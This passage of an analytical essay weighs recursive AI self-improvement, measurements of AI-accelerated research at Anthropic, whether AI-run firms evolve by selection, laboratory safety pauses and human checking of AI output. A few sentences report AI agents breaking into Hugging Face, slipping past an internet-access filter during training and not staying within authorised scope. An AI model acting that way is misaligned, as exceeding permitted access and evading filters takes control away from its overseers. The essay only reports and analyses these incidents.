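| Scaling | More computing power, larger models and more data | Whether the growth can last long enough |
| New paradigms | Designs or training methods quite unlike today's | Nobody can forecast breakthroughs |
| Collectives of AI agents | Dividing work among many systems | How large groups of agents gain abilities is poorly understood |
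| Recursive improvement | AI doing the research that improves AI | Gains could explode, fade out or do anything in between |

The case for scaling rests on three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars on it, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much out of it. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 each year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. For every copy of a model that a company can run today, it could run more than one for each person on Earth. Genewein and colleagues stress that each trend is uncertain and might not last, and larger models would use up some of the gain.

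Even if individual models never got beyond human level, a laboratory might be able to run millions of them. This makes the collective route seem less of a rival to the single-agent scenario. Genewein and colleagues even allow that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies of one system. The collectives they describe are made up of AI agents, and one example is a fully automated corporation. Such a group might emerge from a market in AI services, but somebody could also design it, choosing how many agents to start and what each should do. Because AI systems can exchange information so quickly, an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, and the group would need fewer layers of management than a human company.

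Recursive improvement can also happen in several ways, which Genewein and colleagues compare with different kinds of human evolution. AI systems can change the code and hardware of their successors, somewhat as genetic changes alter bodies. They can produce proofs, tools and training data that later systems learn from, as people learn from books. They can also divide up work and use the resources this frees to support more specialists, as human societies do. Even with physics books to learn from, Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had had to farm all day.

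AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, improved by training on data it generated itself, while its design stayed the same. It played chess against itself, learned from the results and then played better games to learn from, until it was far stronger than any person. This only loosely resembles evolution, because the developers set up the whole loop and the rules of chess determined the winner.

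Genewein and colleagues list seven possible obstacles. Developers could run short of good training data, money, chips or electricity. Today's neural networks could be the wrong kind of system. Research could get harder as the easier discoveries run out, and governments could slow it down after an accident or a public backlash. We can infer little from these obstacles about whether people will be part of the first superintelligence, since a firm that mixes people with AI needs data and electricity too.

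People might have a more lasting role if there is an "abstraction barrier", meaning that AI systems trained mostly on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no science from Newton onward. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but no person living before Newton could have done so either. Developing the theory took a whole society more than two centuries of observation and argument. The example is therefore better evidence that new concepts require observations and experiments than that they require human beings. If so, the time experiments take would limit the speed of improvement, whether people or machines ran them.

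The "evaluation problem" is how to measure a system's progress once it is better than the people who test it. The rules of the game determined whether AlphaZero had won, but no comparable rule shows whether one scientific adviser is wiser than another. Without a good measure, a system that keeps improving its score may only be getting better at exploiting flaws in the test. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI could help create new tests, but keeping the tests both general and safe is an open problem.

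### How far the laboratories have got

The companies have moved from talking about this loop to setting dates for parts of it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. A target is strong evidence of what a company is trying to do but not of when it will succeed, and Good's own forecast of superintelligence in the twentieth century was wrong.

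According to figures published by Anthropic and reported in Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company's model Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude at least did large pieces under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

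Anthropic produced these figures itself, with Claude's help. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, explains that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. A rater with a consistent bias could still detect a rise from almost nothing to a quarter, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact share. But the share of tasks doesn't show how much automation has sped up the research.

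In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). In November, METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff.

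METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in one of Anthropic's recent reports, partly because METR's measurement covered models that Anthropic had not released. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI but called that number very uncertain. If the number is right, Anthropic would have been moving at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

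Staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, they said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not make a whole company equally fast. Amdahl's law describes the second problem: the slow part of a job limits how fast the whole can go. If AI does half of the work 12 times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the total time falls to

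1/2 + 1/24 ≈ 54 per cent,

which makes the company only about 1.85 times as fast. So the staff could be right about their own tasks and METR could still be right about the company. The Decoder reports that people's review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that evidence about automated AI research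 across the field depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic went further than it had in August. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic based the decision on its overall progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but the filing is partly a forecast, so it adds little to METR's measurement.

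### When faster research would sustain itself

Research that goes twice as fast may still slow down later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when progress would keep accelerating even if a laboratory's staff and computers stopped growing. This condition, which the paper calls a self-sustaining acceleration, is weaker than an intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense, where ability becomes infinite in a finite time.

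Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. Better algorithms affect later research directly, by making the next improvement easier or harder to find. They also affect it through AI, because better algorithms produce abler models, which then help with research. The total effect is

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI ability × effect of AI ability on research).

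Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 per cent. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if these elasticities total more than 1.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, better algorithms raise AI ability one for one, and ability has an effect of 0.3 on research. The total effect is then 0.7. When the laboratory's algorithms become twice as efficient, it finds improvements 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as fast. But it now needs improvements twice as large for the same percentage growth, so growth slows by about 19 per cent. If AI then becomes more useful to researchers, and the effect of ability rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the total becomes 1.1. The next doubling makes research 2^1.1, or about 2.14, times as fast, and growth speeds up by about 7 per cent.

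Good didn't consider whether researchers would improve faster than the problems got harder. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below 1, so steady growth has required more and more research. AI would have to make up the difference. Even fully automating research might not be enough, because shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could still limit it.

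Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. They calculated that, to sustain an acceleration, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggested a figure of about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents. Over 10 points, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the roughly fourfold increase required. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough, although it seemed to be getting stronger and might pass the threshold soon.

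They published this estimate in September, before METR's assessment. The later evidence suggests AI was helping more than many people had thought, but it doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining. Anthropic's computing power was still growing during the year METR studied, so nobody saw what would have happened without that growth. The two works also aren't fully independent, since Cunningham works at METR. The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, which gives that view some support, but it had little confidence in this conclusion. The extrapolation also relies heavily on recent data from one company.

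Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad ability. AI might become extremely good at improving AI training, where a computer can quickly check each result, while improving much more slowly at treating patients or running a supply chain. METR acknowledged that its measure may exaggerate progress because its tasks are easy to verify. A machine that was superhuman only at AI research would not be superintelligent, but it might be able to build a machine that was.

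### What "design" means for a trained system

Good wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require more understanding of the human brain, human thought or both, and much of his paper is a theory of how groups of brain cells hold meanings and memories. Today's laboratories have mostly built their systems without that understanding. They choose the structure of a network, the data and an objective, such as predicting the next word or reaching the right answer to a problem. A training algorithm then adjusts billions of numbers until the network scores well. Genewein and colleagues note that learning can be seen as a search through possible models. Developers decide what counts as success in that search, but they don't program the abilities of the model it finds.

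Suppose an insurer orders a model that estimates repair costs from photographs. If expensive cars in the street predict expensive kitchens, the model might learn during training to estimate how rich a neighbourhood is. The developer built the cost estimator on purpose, but nobody designed its ability to estimate wealth. The gap between what the developer designs and what the model learns is much wider for a general model, because "answer questions well" covers almost anything.

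People can make something on purpose without understanding how it works. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and John Vane explained how it relieves pain only in 1971. Aspirin was still made on purpose, because the company wanted a painkiller and tested for one. If OpenAI meets its 2028 target for an AI researcher, that system will have been built on purpose in the same sense, even if its developers can't explain how it gets its ideas.

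Training by search makes the first step in Good's argument easier, since a machine can build a better machine by running a better search, without a theory of thought. But it also makes later steps depend on experiments, which take time and a great deal of computing power, however clever the designer is. A machine that inherited today's methods would have to train a successor and see how it performed, whereas Good's machine could have designed one by reasoning alone.

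Developers may also fail to notice what they have made. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If experts with access to internal data can't agree on when a model crossed a threshold set by its own developer, a laboratory could build a superintelligence on purpose and still be unsure when it had done so.

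A laboratory building superintelligence is itself a human-machine system. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time, with people supervising them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures. In one, progress levels off. In another, AI improves itself without people. In the third, which falls between these, people keep control of the direction while 100-person companies do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people. Anthropic sees itself on this path. Such a company might meet a very demanding standard for superintelligence before any of its models did so alone. It would also be under competitive pressure. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, while METR was documenting how much Anthropic had sped up.

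So a laboratory could fit both accounts. Competition may explain why several companies are building such systems, while design explains much of what they build. But a superintelligent company would still differ in practice from a superintelligent machine. If a rival stole a laboratory's best model and matched the laboratory's research within a month, with a few computers and no experienced staff, the ability would have been in the model. If the rival had the same computers as the laboratory but got little out of the copy, much of the ability must have been in the laboratory's people, tools and habits of work. For now, the second result seems more likely, since METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

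## Do organisations that use AI evolve by selection?

If much of a laboratory's ability lies in its people, tools and habits of work, competition between laboratories might improve those habits as selection improves a species. *Machine Culture*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a research programme based on a similar expectation, that competition between "superminds", or groups that combine people and AI systems, will shape future progress more than competition between individuals or between groups of people alone.

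Competition alone doesn't make anything evolve, though. Firms and states compete and fail, but few produce new firms or states, and the new ones often don't resemble those that produced them.

### Why bankruptcies build so little

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) responded to a claim that selection is inescapable wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. He agreed that corporations compete, sometimes die and occasionally spin off new companies, but asked how much selection this produces.

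Yudkowsky's main doubt concerns heredity. Much of a corporation's character comes from a few senior people, and a chief executive can't split in two like a bacterium. If each spin-off keeps half of what makes its parent distinctive, only a sixteenth is left after four generations, and whatever selection first favoured has almost vanished. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters, which gives small advantages time to spread and build on one another. He calculates that a gene with a 3 per cent advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population. If a firm took ten years to produce a successor, that would be 7,680 years.

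In some industries, companies do descend from other companies. In 1957, eight employees left William Shockley's semiconductor company in California and founded Fairchild, and in 1968 two of the eight left Fairchild to found Intel. The new companies inherited a lot of technical knowledge. But people often found a spin-off because they disagree with the parent company about something. The eight left largely because they couldn't stand the way Shockley ran his company, so they had no wish to copy it.

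Bankruptcy removes incompetent companies, so the surviving ones are probably better than the average company ever founded. Yudkowsky compares this to the night sky. We don't see the stars that burned out early, but long-lived stars don't pass their longevity on to new stars, and nobody expects a star to contain complicated machinery that evolved to keep it burning.

In his view, people design the complicated features of companies, and bankruptcy adds only a few bits of information. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, so a process that removes half of all firms supplies one bit. If a tenth of firms fail each year, the failures supply at most about 0.15 bits (log₂(1 ÷ 0.9)) per year. Even with perfect inheritance, bankruptcies would need about 660 years to specify a 100-bit feature.

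But selection can do harm without building anything complicated. A commenter under the post imagined tiny self-copying machines with a circuit that eventually stops them. If one machine's offspring lacked the circuit, they could multiply without limit after a single step of selection. An insurer can drop the rule that a person must approve large claims just as easily, because leaving something out takes hardly any information. Yudkowsky's argument is good evidence that selection won't invent a superintelligent company, but much weaker evidence that it won't strip the safeguards from a company that people have designed.

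### McShea's doubts about human societies

States and societies also don't clearly have offspring. In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, the biologist Daniel McShea (2023) compared them with the cells, bodies and insect colonies that earlier evolutionary transitions produced.

McShea's first doubt is whether a society is enough of an entity for selection to act on. He defines an entity as a set of parts with stronger connections to one another than to anything outside. Chocolates in a box, for example, stop being separate entities if they melt together. Cells sit inside organs, but people belong to a family, a tennis club, an employer and a country all at once, and these groups overlap. According to McShea, Stephen Stearns's *Are We Stalled Part Way Through a Major Evolutionary Transition* (2007) suggested that the transition may have stalled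 when the boundaries between groups became fuzzy.

McShea also distinguishes three ways selection can work: some things last longer than their rivals, some grow faster, and some leave more offspring. An aspen can take over a hillside by sending up new stems from its roots, without producing a single seedling. But each improvement then has to arise somewhere in that one plant and can spread only as fast as the plant grows. In a population that reproduces, selection acts on thousands of variants at once, which is why biologists credit reproduction with the evolution of eyes, hormones and ant colonies. Human societies mostly last or grow, and most of them probably leave no daughter societies.

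His other two reasons concern the parts. One is that people can change roles. Members of the most integrated animal colonies specialise early and for life, and a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell, but a firefighter occasionally becomes a pianist. The other is that parts of a larger organism tend to lose parts of their own. Mitochondria lost most of their genes, and cells in a body have fewer internal structures than free-living single cells. People have lost nothing comparable, and a person could still survive alone in the wild.

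McShea calls these judgements impressionistic and lists the data that would test them. He also allows that societies may have become individuals by some route of their own. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* explains that the editors put his paper last in their journal issue to stress how speculative the subject still is.

A firm fits some of McShea's criteria better than a society does. An insurer, for example, has a payroll, a legal boundary and employees who spend most of the working week on its business. If it replaced some of them with AI agents, it might acquire parts that can do only one job, such as a small model cut down from a larger one to sort claims. McShea treats lifelong specialisation and lost parts as signs that selection has acted on the whole system. But an engineer would have cut down the insurer's model to save money. Design can leave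 the same marks as selection, so these signs would be misleading in a firm that uses AI.

The absence of offspring is a harder objection to answer. In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) considers it decisive, because a group that can't reproduce independently can't accumulate adaptations of its own. He applies this to a proposal by Yohay Carmel, one of the journal issue's editors, who traces six transitions from bands of foragers to, tentatively, a single global network. Part of Carmel's evidence is that people increasingly can't manage without one another. Nejad Kourki agrees, but replies that the members of a society can become thoroughly interdependent without the society ever producing another one.

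### Firms that could copy themselves

AI might remove this obstacle for businesses. Rainey points out in his 2026 paper that businesses are separate, varied and competitive, but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a portable AI system contained all of a company's routines, accumulated knowledge, training methods and decision rules, someone could copy it to a new place and recruit new people to work with it. The new company would resemble its parent and could pass on those similarities to its own copies.

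Rainey credits some of his thinking about business structures to Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt argues that firms seldom replicate now because training people and transferring an organisation's structure takes a lot of time and money. AI agents could carry most of the structure to a new firm, which would hire and train people only where it still needed them. Schönfeldt's results, which he calls preliminary, are theoretical. He compares the properties such firms would have with the conditions that led to evolutionary transitions in biology.

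Our insurer might do this when it enters another country. It would copy its claims agents, their notes, its pricing rules and its course for new staff, then hire forty local people. If the new company did well, it could do the same in a third country. Copies would come much faster than ordinary spin-offs. Yudkowsky's 768 generations would take 64 years at one a month.

But the pace of selection depends on how quickly resources become available to newcomers, not on the number of copies. Yudkowsky notes that selection needs a large part of the population to die repeatedly to free those resources. For insurers, customers are such a resource. If a tenth of the market changes hands each year, the equivalent of a full generation takes about ten years, however quickly a firm can copy its software.

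Whether an organisation has reproduced also depends on who controls the copies. If head office owns every branch and updates all of its agents overnight, the company has grown rather than reproduced. Nejad Kourki quotes the philosopher Kim Sterelny's remark that having more cells doesn't make a large tree fitter. The branches would form a population only if each could change its own routines, fail while the others survived and found further companies. Large companies work to prevent such independence because they want customers to get the same service everywhere.

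Perfect copying would also prevent evolution by selection. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to encrypt the instructions of self-copying machines so that any error makes them unreadable. These machines could multiply without evolving, because no change would pass to the next generation. A company that encrypted its AI systems in the same way could open a thousand identical branches, but there would be no differences between them for selection to act on.

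A further difficulty is that portable routines can spread without anyone founding a new firm. An established rival could buy, steal or imitate them, or hire someone who knows how they work. The package of routines would then have many copies, while the firm that wrote it had no offspring. The biologists Davison and Michod, whom Nejad Kourki discusses, have proposed something similar for human prehistory. They treat groups of traditions, such as everything needed to hunt large animals, as the unit that became an individual. Nejad Kourki objects that traditions are more like traits than like organisms. A package of AI instructions and memories is easier to picture as a unit, because it has an exact boundary and someone can run it elsewhere. But if selection acts on the package, the software is what evolves, and the people who work with it are part of its environment.

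The proposal has one advantage over families that hand AI systems down to their children. Schönfeldt expects more intelligent businesses to out-compete others and so be able to afford more copies, which is plausible, whereas there was no particular reason to expect a more intelligent pair of person and AI to have more children. More intelligent businesses aren't guaranteed to out-compete others, though, because a firm can also prosper by wearing down its claimants until they give up.

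Rainey expects such competition to lead companies to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines. Compliance would matter in the insurer's case because forty employees with ideas of their own would make the new company less like the old one. Carmel similarly predicts that societies will control their members more tightly as a transition proceeds. Nejad Kourki doubts that this is inevitable, citing Graeber and Wengrow's argument that early cities in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine grew complex without strong control from above. That objection is weaker against Rainey's prediction, which depends on how faithfully a firm has to copy itself rather than on how complex it is.

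### Lasting longer without leaving offspring

Firms may not need offspring to evolve by natural selection. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) argue in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* that a population can evolve this way if something other than parents keeps its make-up fairly stable over time. They call this stability "memory".

They tested the idea with a computer model of two types of unit, A and B. Neither type reproduces. The surroundings produce both, a little like chemicals forming in the pores of a rock. From time to time a catastrophe destroys every unit, and only the changes the units made to their surroundings can survive. In one simulation the surroundings at first produced B's at twice the rate of A's, but each A made it more likely that more A's would appear. After two catastrophes, A's made up 83 per cent of the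 population.

In another simulation, neither type altered anything, and the only difference was that B's lasted 20 time steps and A's lasted 10. B's became the more common type because they lasted longer.

A market could work the same way, although Papale and colleagues don't model firms. Suppose people found ten AI-run insurers and ten ordinary ones every year, regardless of how earlier ones have done. If the AI-run firms last 20 years and the others 10, there will eventually be 200 AI-run insurers and 100 ordinary ones. AI-run firms will then make up two thirds of the market's insurers, even though none of them has produced new firms. Their share will stop rising at that point, because lasting twice as long only makes them twice as numerous, whereas an advantage in reproduction would keep compounding.

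The share can rise further if the firms change their surroundings as the A's did. AI-run insurers might persuade regulators to accept automated decisions and get garages to send invoices that software can read. That would make it easier for the next founder to start an AI-run insurer. If fifteen of every twenty new insurers were AI-run, the AI-run share would settle at 86 per cent. This seems a more realistic account of how an industry changes than one in which existing firms produce new ones.

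Persistence explains how a type of firm becomes common, but not where its abilities come from. Papale and colleagues left mutation out of their model, and they accept that explaining new traits requires a population that keeps being renewed. McShea would add that a single long-lived entity accumulates improvements one after another, and very slowly. A company can change faster than an aspen because its managers can reorganise it in a year, but then the improvement comes from the managers and persistence only preserves it.

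### Separating selection from imitation

The Price equation splits the change in a trait's average into the part due to selection, Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ *w̄*, and the part due to everything else, E(*w* Δ*z*) ÷ *w̄*.

For firms, let *z* be 1 if AI runs the firm and 0 if people do, so the average of *z* is the share of AI-run firms. Let *w* be the number of successors a firm has a year later, counting the firm itself if it is still in business and any companies copied from it. Selection therefore includes both persistence and reproduction. The second term covers successors that differ from the original, including a firm that has switched between human and AI management.

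Suppose half of all firms are AI-run and leave 1.2 successors on average, while the others leave 1.0. The average number of successors is 1.1. The covariance is the average of *w* times *z*, which is 0.6, minus the product of their averages, 1.1 × 0.5, which leaves 0.05. If every successor resembles the original, the second term is zero and the share rises by

0.05 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 4.5 percentage points,

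from 50 to 54.5 per cent.

Now suppose a fraction *m* of the successors of AI-run firms go back to being run by people, perhaps because the agents don't work without the colleagues who set them up. The change in the share of AI-run firms becomes (0.05 − 0.6*m*) ÷ 1.1, which is zero when *m* is about 8.3 per cent. If more than one successor in twelve goes back, the share falls, even though AI-run firms leave 20 per cent more successors than their rivals. Yudkowsky's point about heredity is very strong here, since few spin-offs resemble their parents that closely.

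Firms can also change in the other direction. If every successor of an AI-run firm is also AI-run, and one in ten of the other firms' successors chooses to adopt AI, the second term is 0.05 ÷ 1.1. That adds another 4.5 points, exactly as much as selection did.

| What happens to successors | Effect of selection, in points | Effect of changes, in points | AI-run share after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
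| All resemble the original | +4.5 | 0 | 54.5% |
| 8.3% of AI-run firms' successors lose the trait | +4.5 | −4.5 | 50.0% |
| 20% of AI-run firms' successors lose the trait | +4.5 | −10.9 | 43.6% |
| 10% of the other firms' successors adopt the trait | +4.5 | +4.5 | 59.1% |

The last column alone doesn't show that selection was equally strong in every row. The distinction matters in practice because selection spreads AI only if it helps firms survive or multiply, whereas imitation spreads whatever managers believe will help, and they can be wrong. Imitation is also easier to undo, because managers can change their minds but a bankrupt firm can't.

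### What the adoption figures can show

The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to about 22 per cent in July 2026, based on responses to the same Census Bureau question. The figures come from two works published in August 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and *AI and Employment* by the economist Alex Tabarrok.

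For selection alone to explain this rise, with no firm changing its practice and no new firms opening, 22 per cent of the non-users would have had to close in eight months while every user survived. In an ordinary year only about a tenth of American firms close, or roughly 7 per cent in eight months. Even if all of those had been non-users, the share of firms using AI would have risen only to 19.4 per cent. If as many new firms had also opened and been twice as likely to use AI as existing firms were in November, the share would have reached about 20.5 per cent. These assumptions greatly exaggerate the effect of selection, because plenty of AI users fail too, and the share still falls short of 22 per cent. Much of the rise, and probably most of it, must have come from managers who decided to start using AI.

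The case is clearer still among big companies. McKinsey, a consulting firm, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. For selection alone to produce that increase, about 45 per cent of the companies that weren't scaling up would have had to disappear within a year, and large companies disappear at a far lower rate. Some of the change might reflect who answered the survey, but bankruptcies can explain very little of it.

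McKinsey also found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their earnings had stayed at 37 per cent. Profits may lag behind the adoption of agents. But so far there is little sign that companies using AI are outperforming those that don't, so the covariance that drives selection is probably small. Many managers seem to be acting on what they expect from AI, or fear from their rivals, before it has affected their earnings.

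Imitation could still be another kind of selection if managers copied the practices that had made other firms successful. The practices would then multiply even though the firms didn't. Sterelny doubts that culture usually works like this, because people combine what they learn from many others with what they find out for themselves, so a practice has no clear parent. AI weakens his objection, since one company can copy another's file of instructions word for word. But good practices don't always spread. When a commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that corporations would copy successful ideas, another replied that American manufacturers had mostly ignored W. Edwards Deming's statistical methods of quality control for decades.

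Better data could settle how much each process contributes. Researchers would need to follow the same firms for several years and record which closed, which started or stopped using AI, and which founded new companies that worked in the same way. An overall adoption rate isn't enough to separate these processes.

### Whether a company can decline

If managers' choices drive most of the change, it matters a lot whether they could choose not to use AI. According to the Census figures, 78 per cent of American firms were not using it in July 2026, and there was no wave of closures among them. But many of these are small businesses with little use for it, so their survival is weaker evidence that an insurer could do without AI once its rivals have all used it to cut costs.

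AI laboratories face this pressure most strongly. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This rule makes sense for one company but works badly if every company follows it. Only one laboratory can be far ahead of the rest, so at most one would ever pause, and in a close race none would.

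Several laboratories voluntarily paused work within six months of the news site Transformer's report on the decision, *The end of voluntary pauses*. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

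In late September, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, after an agent had slipped past a filter on its internet access during training. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

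The August pause seems to have done OpenAI little harm. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and four days later Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, ranked Astra joint first with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September and was ahead by the end of the month, so OpenAI would have lost first place for a while even if it had kept to its October plan. OpenAI did not obviously lose customers either. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported on 29 September that its annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, while a report in mid-August had put it above $40 billion.

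These events show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks and survive. They are a weak test of whether it could stop for a year, because several of its main rivals were holding something back at the same time. OpenAI also had its own reasons to be careful after a public accident, including the threat of lawsuits and government investigations, so giving up a dangerous model did not necessarily mean giving up profit. Anthropic's decision in February concerned the harder case, in which one laboratory holds back for a long time while the others carry on.

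Rivals can hold back more easily if they accept the same burden. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, he committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Keeping this promise puts neither firm at a disadvantage to the other, but it doesn't require either of them to slow down.

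An insurer that uses AI agents to process claims must decide whether to keep its human claims handlers. If the handlers still catch mistakes that the agents miss, a rival that dismisses its own handlers may regret it. Otherwise, the insurer is paying their salaries for nothing, and the pressure to let them go will grow every year.

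## Do people still improve on what machines do alone?

The insurer's question about its claims handlers also applies to a human-machine superintelligence. If the people in it add nothing to what the machines do, competition will gradually turn it into a machine system with human owners.

Anyone who expects a collective superintelligence assumes that a group can have abilities beyond those of its members. Psychologists have tested this assumption on groups of people, without any AI.

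### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. They put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five and gave each group a range of tasks, such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain why many scores rise and fall together. In each of their two studies, a single factor accounted for a little over 40 per cent of the variation in groups' scores. General intelligence typically accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in individuals' scores.

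Forty of the groups also played draughts against a computer. The factor predicted their performance, with a correlation of 0.52, but their members' average intelligence did not significantly predict it. Groups scored higher on the factor when their members were good at reading emotions from pictures of eyes and when nobody dominated the conversation.

Crede and Howardson (2017) questioned this result in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*. They re-examined six earlier samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They also suspected that some participants hadn't tried very hard. A group that makes no effort does badly at everything, which makes its scores look as if they share a common cause. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, and Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence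 in human groups*, found strong support for the factor in 22 studies of 1,356 groups.

Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that all 22 studies came from the same research team. In their own test of 29 student groups, two factors fitted the results better than one. They also cite research in which the average IQ of a group's members explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. In an earlier analysis of 857 groups, *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) found that the factor's correlation with performance on other group tasks was only 0.26. It therefore explained about 7 per cent of the differences in performance (0.26 squared), compared with 27 per cent in the draughts games. Some of the original team now favour a hierarchy with separate factors for memory, attention and reasoning (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025, *The Structure of Collective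 Intelligence*).

The way people work together therefore plausibly affects what a group can do, but it is doubtful that each group has a single general intelligence. The experiments also don't show that weak members improve on what a much stronger member could do alone, as people would have to do in a group with far more capable machines.

### When a human checker helps

Suppose an AI model gives the right answer with probability *a*. A person checks every answer, corrects a share *c* of the model's errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its right answers. The pair is then right with probability

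*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Suppose a claims handler corrects half of the model's errors (*c* = 0.5) and spoils one right answer in twenty (*f* = 0.05). If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, the pair scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 90.5 per cent, so the handler helps a little. If a better model is right 99 per cent of the time, the pair scores 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 94.55 per cent, and the insurer would do better without her. She is as good at her job as before, but the better model leaves her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

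The pair beats the model alone only if the model's accuracy is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *f*), which is about 91 per cent for this handler. She would improve the better model's results only if she spoiled fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers.

The insurer could also show the handler fewer claims. Suppose the better model gets 10 claims in 1,000 wrong and marks 50 as doubtful, including 8 of the 10 errors. If she checks only those 50, correcting 4 errors and changing about 2 right answers to wrong ones, accuracy rises from 99 to about 99.2 per cent. So a fallible person can still improve on a very accurate machine, provided somebody or something can tell where the machine is likely to be wrong.

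### Experiments with people and AI

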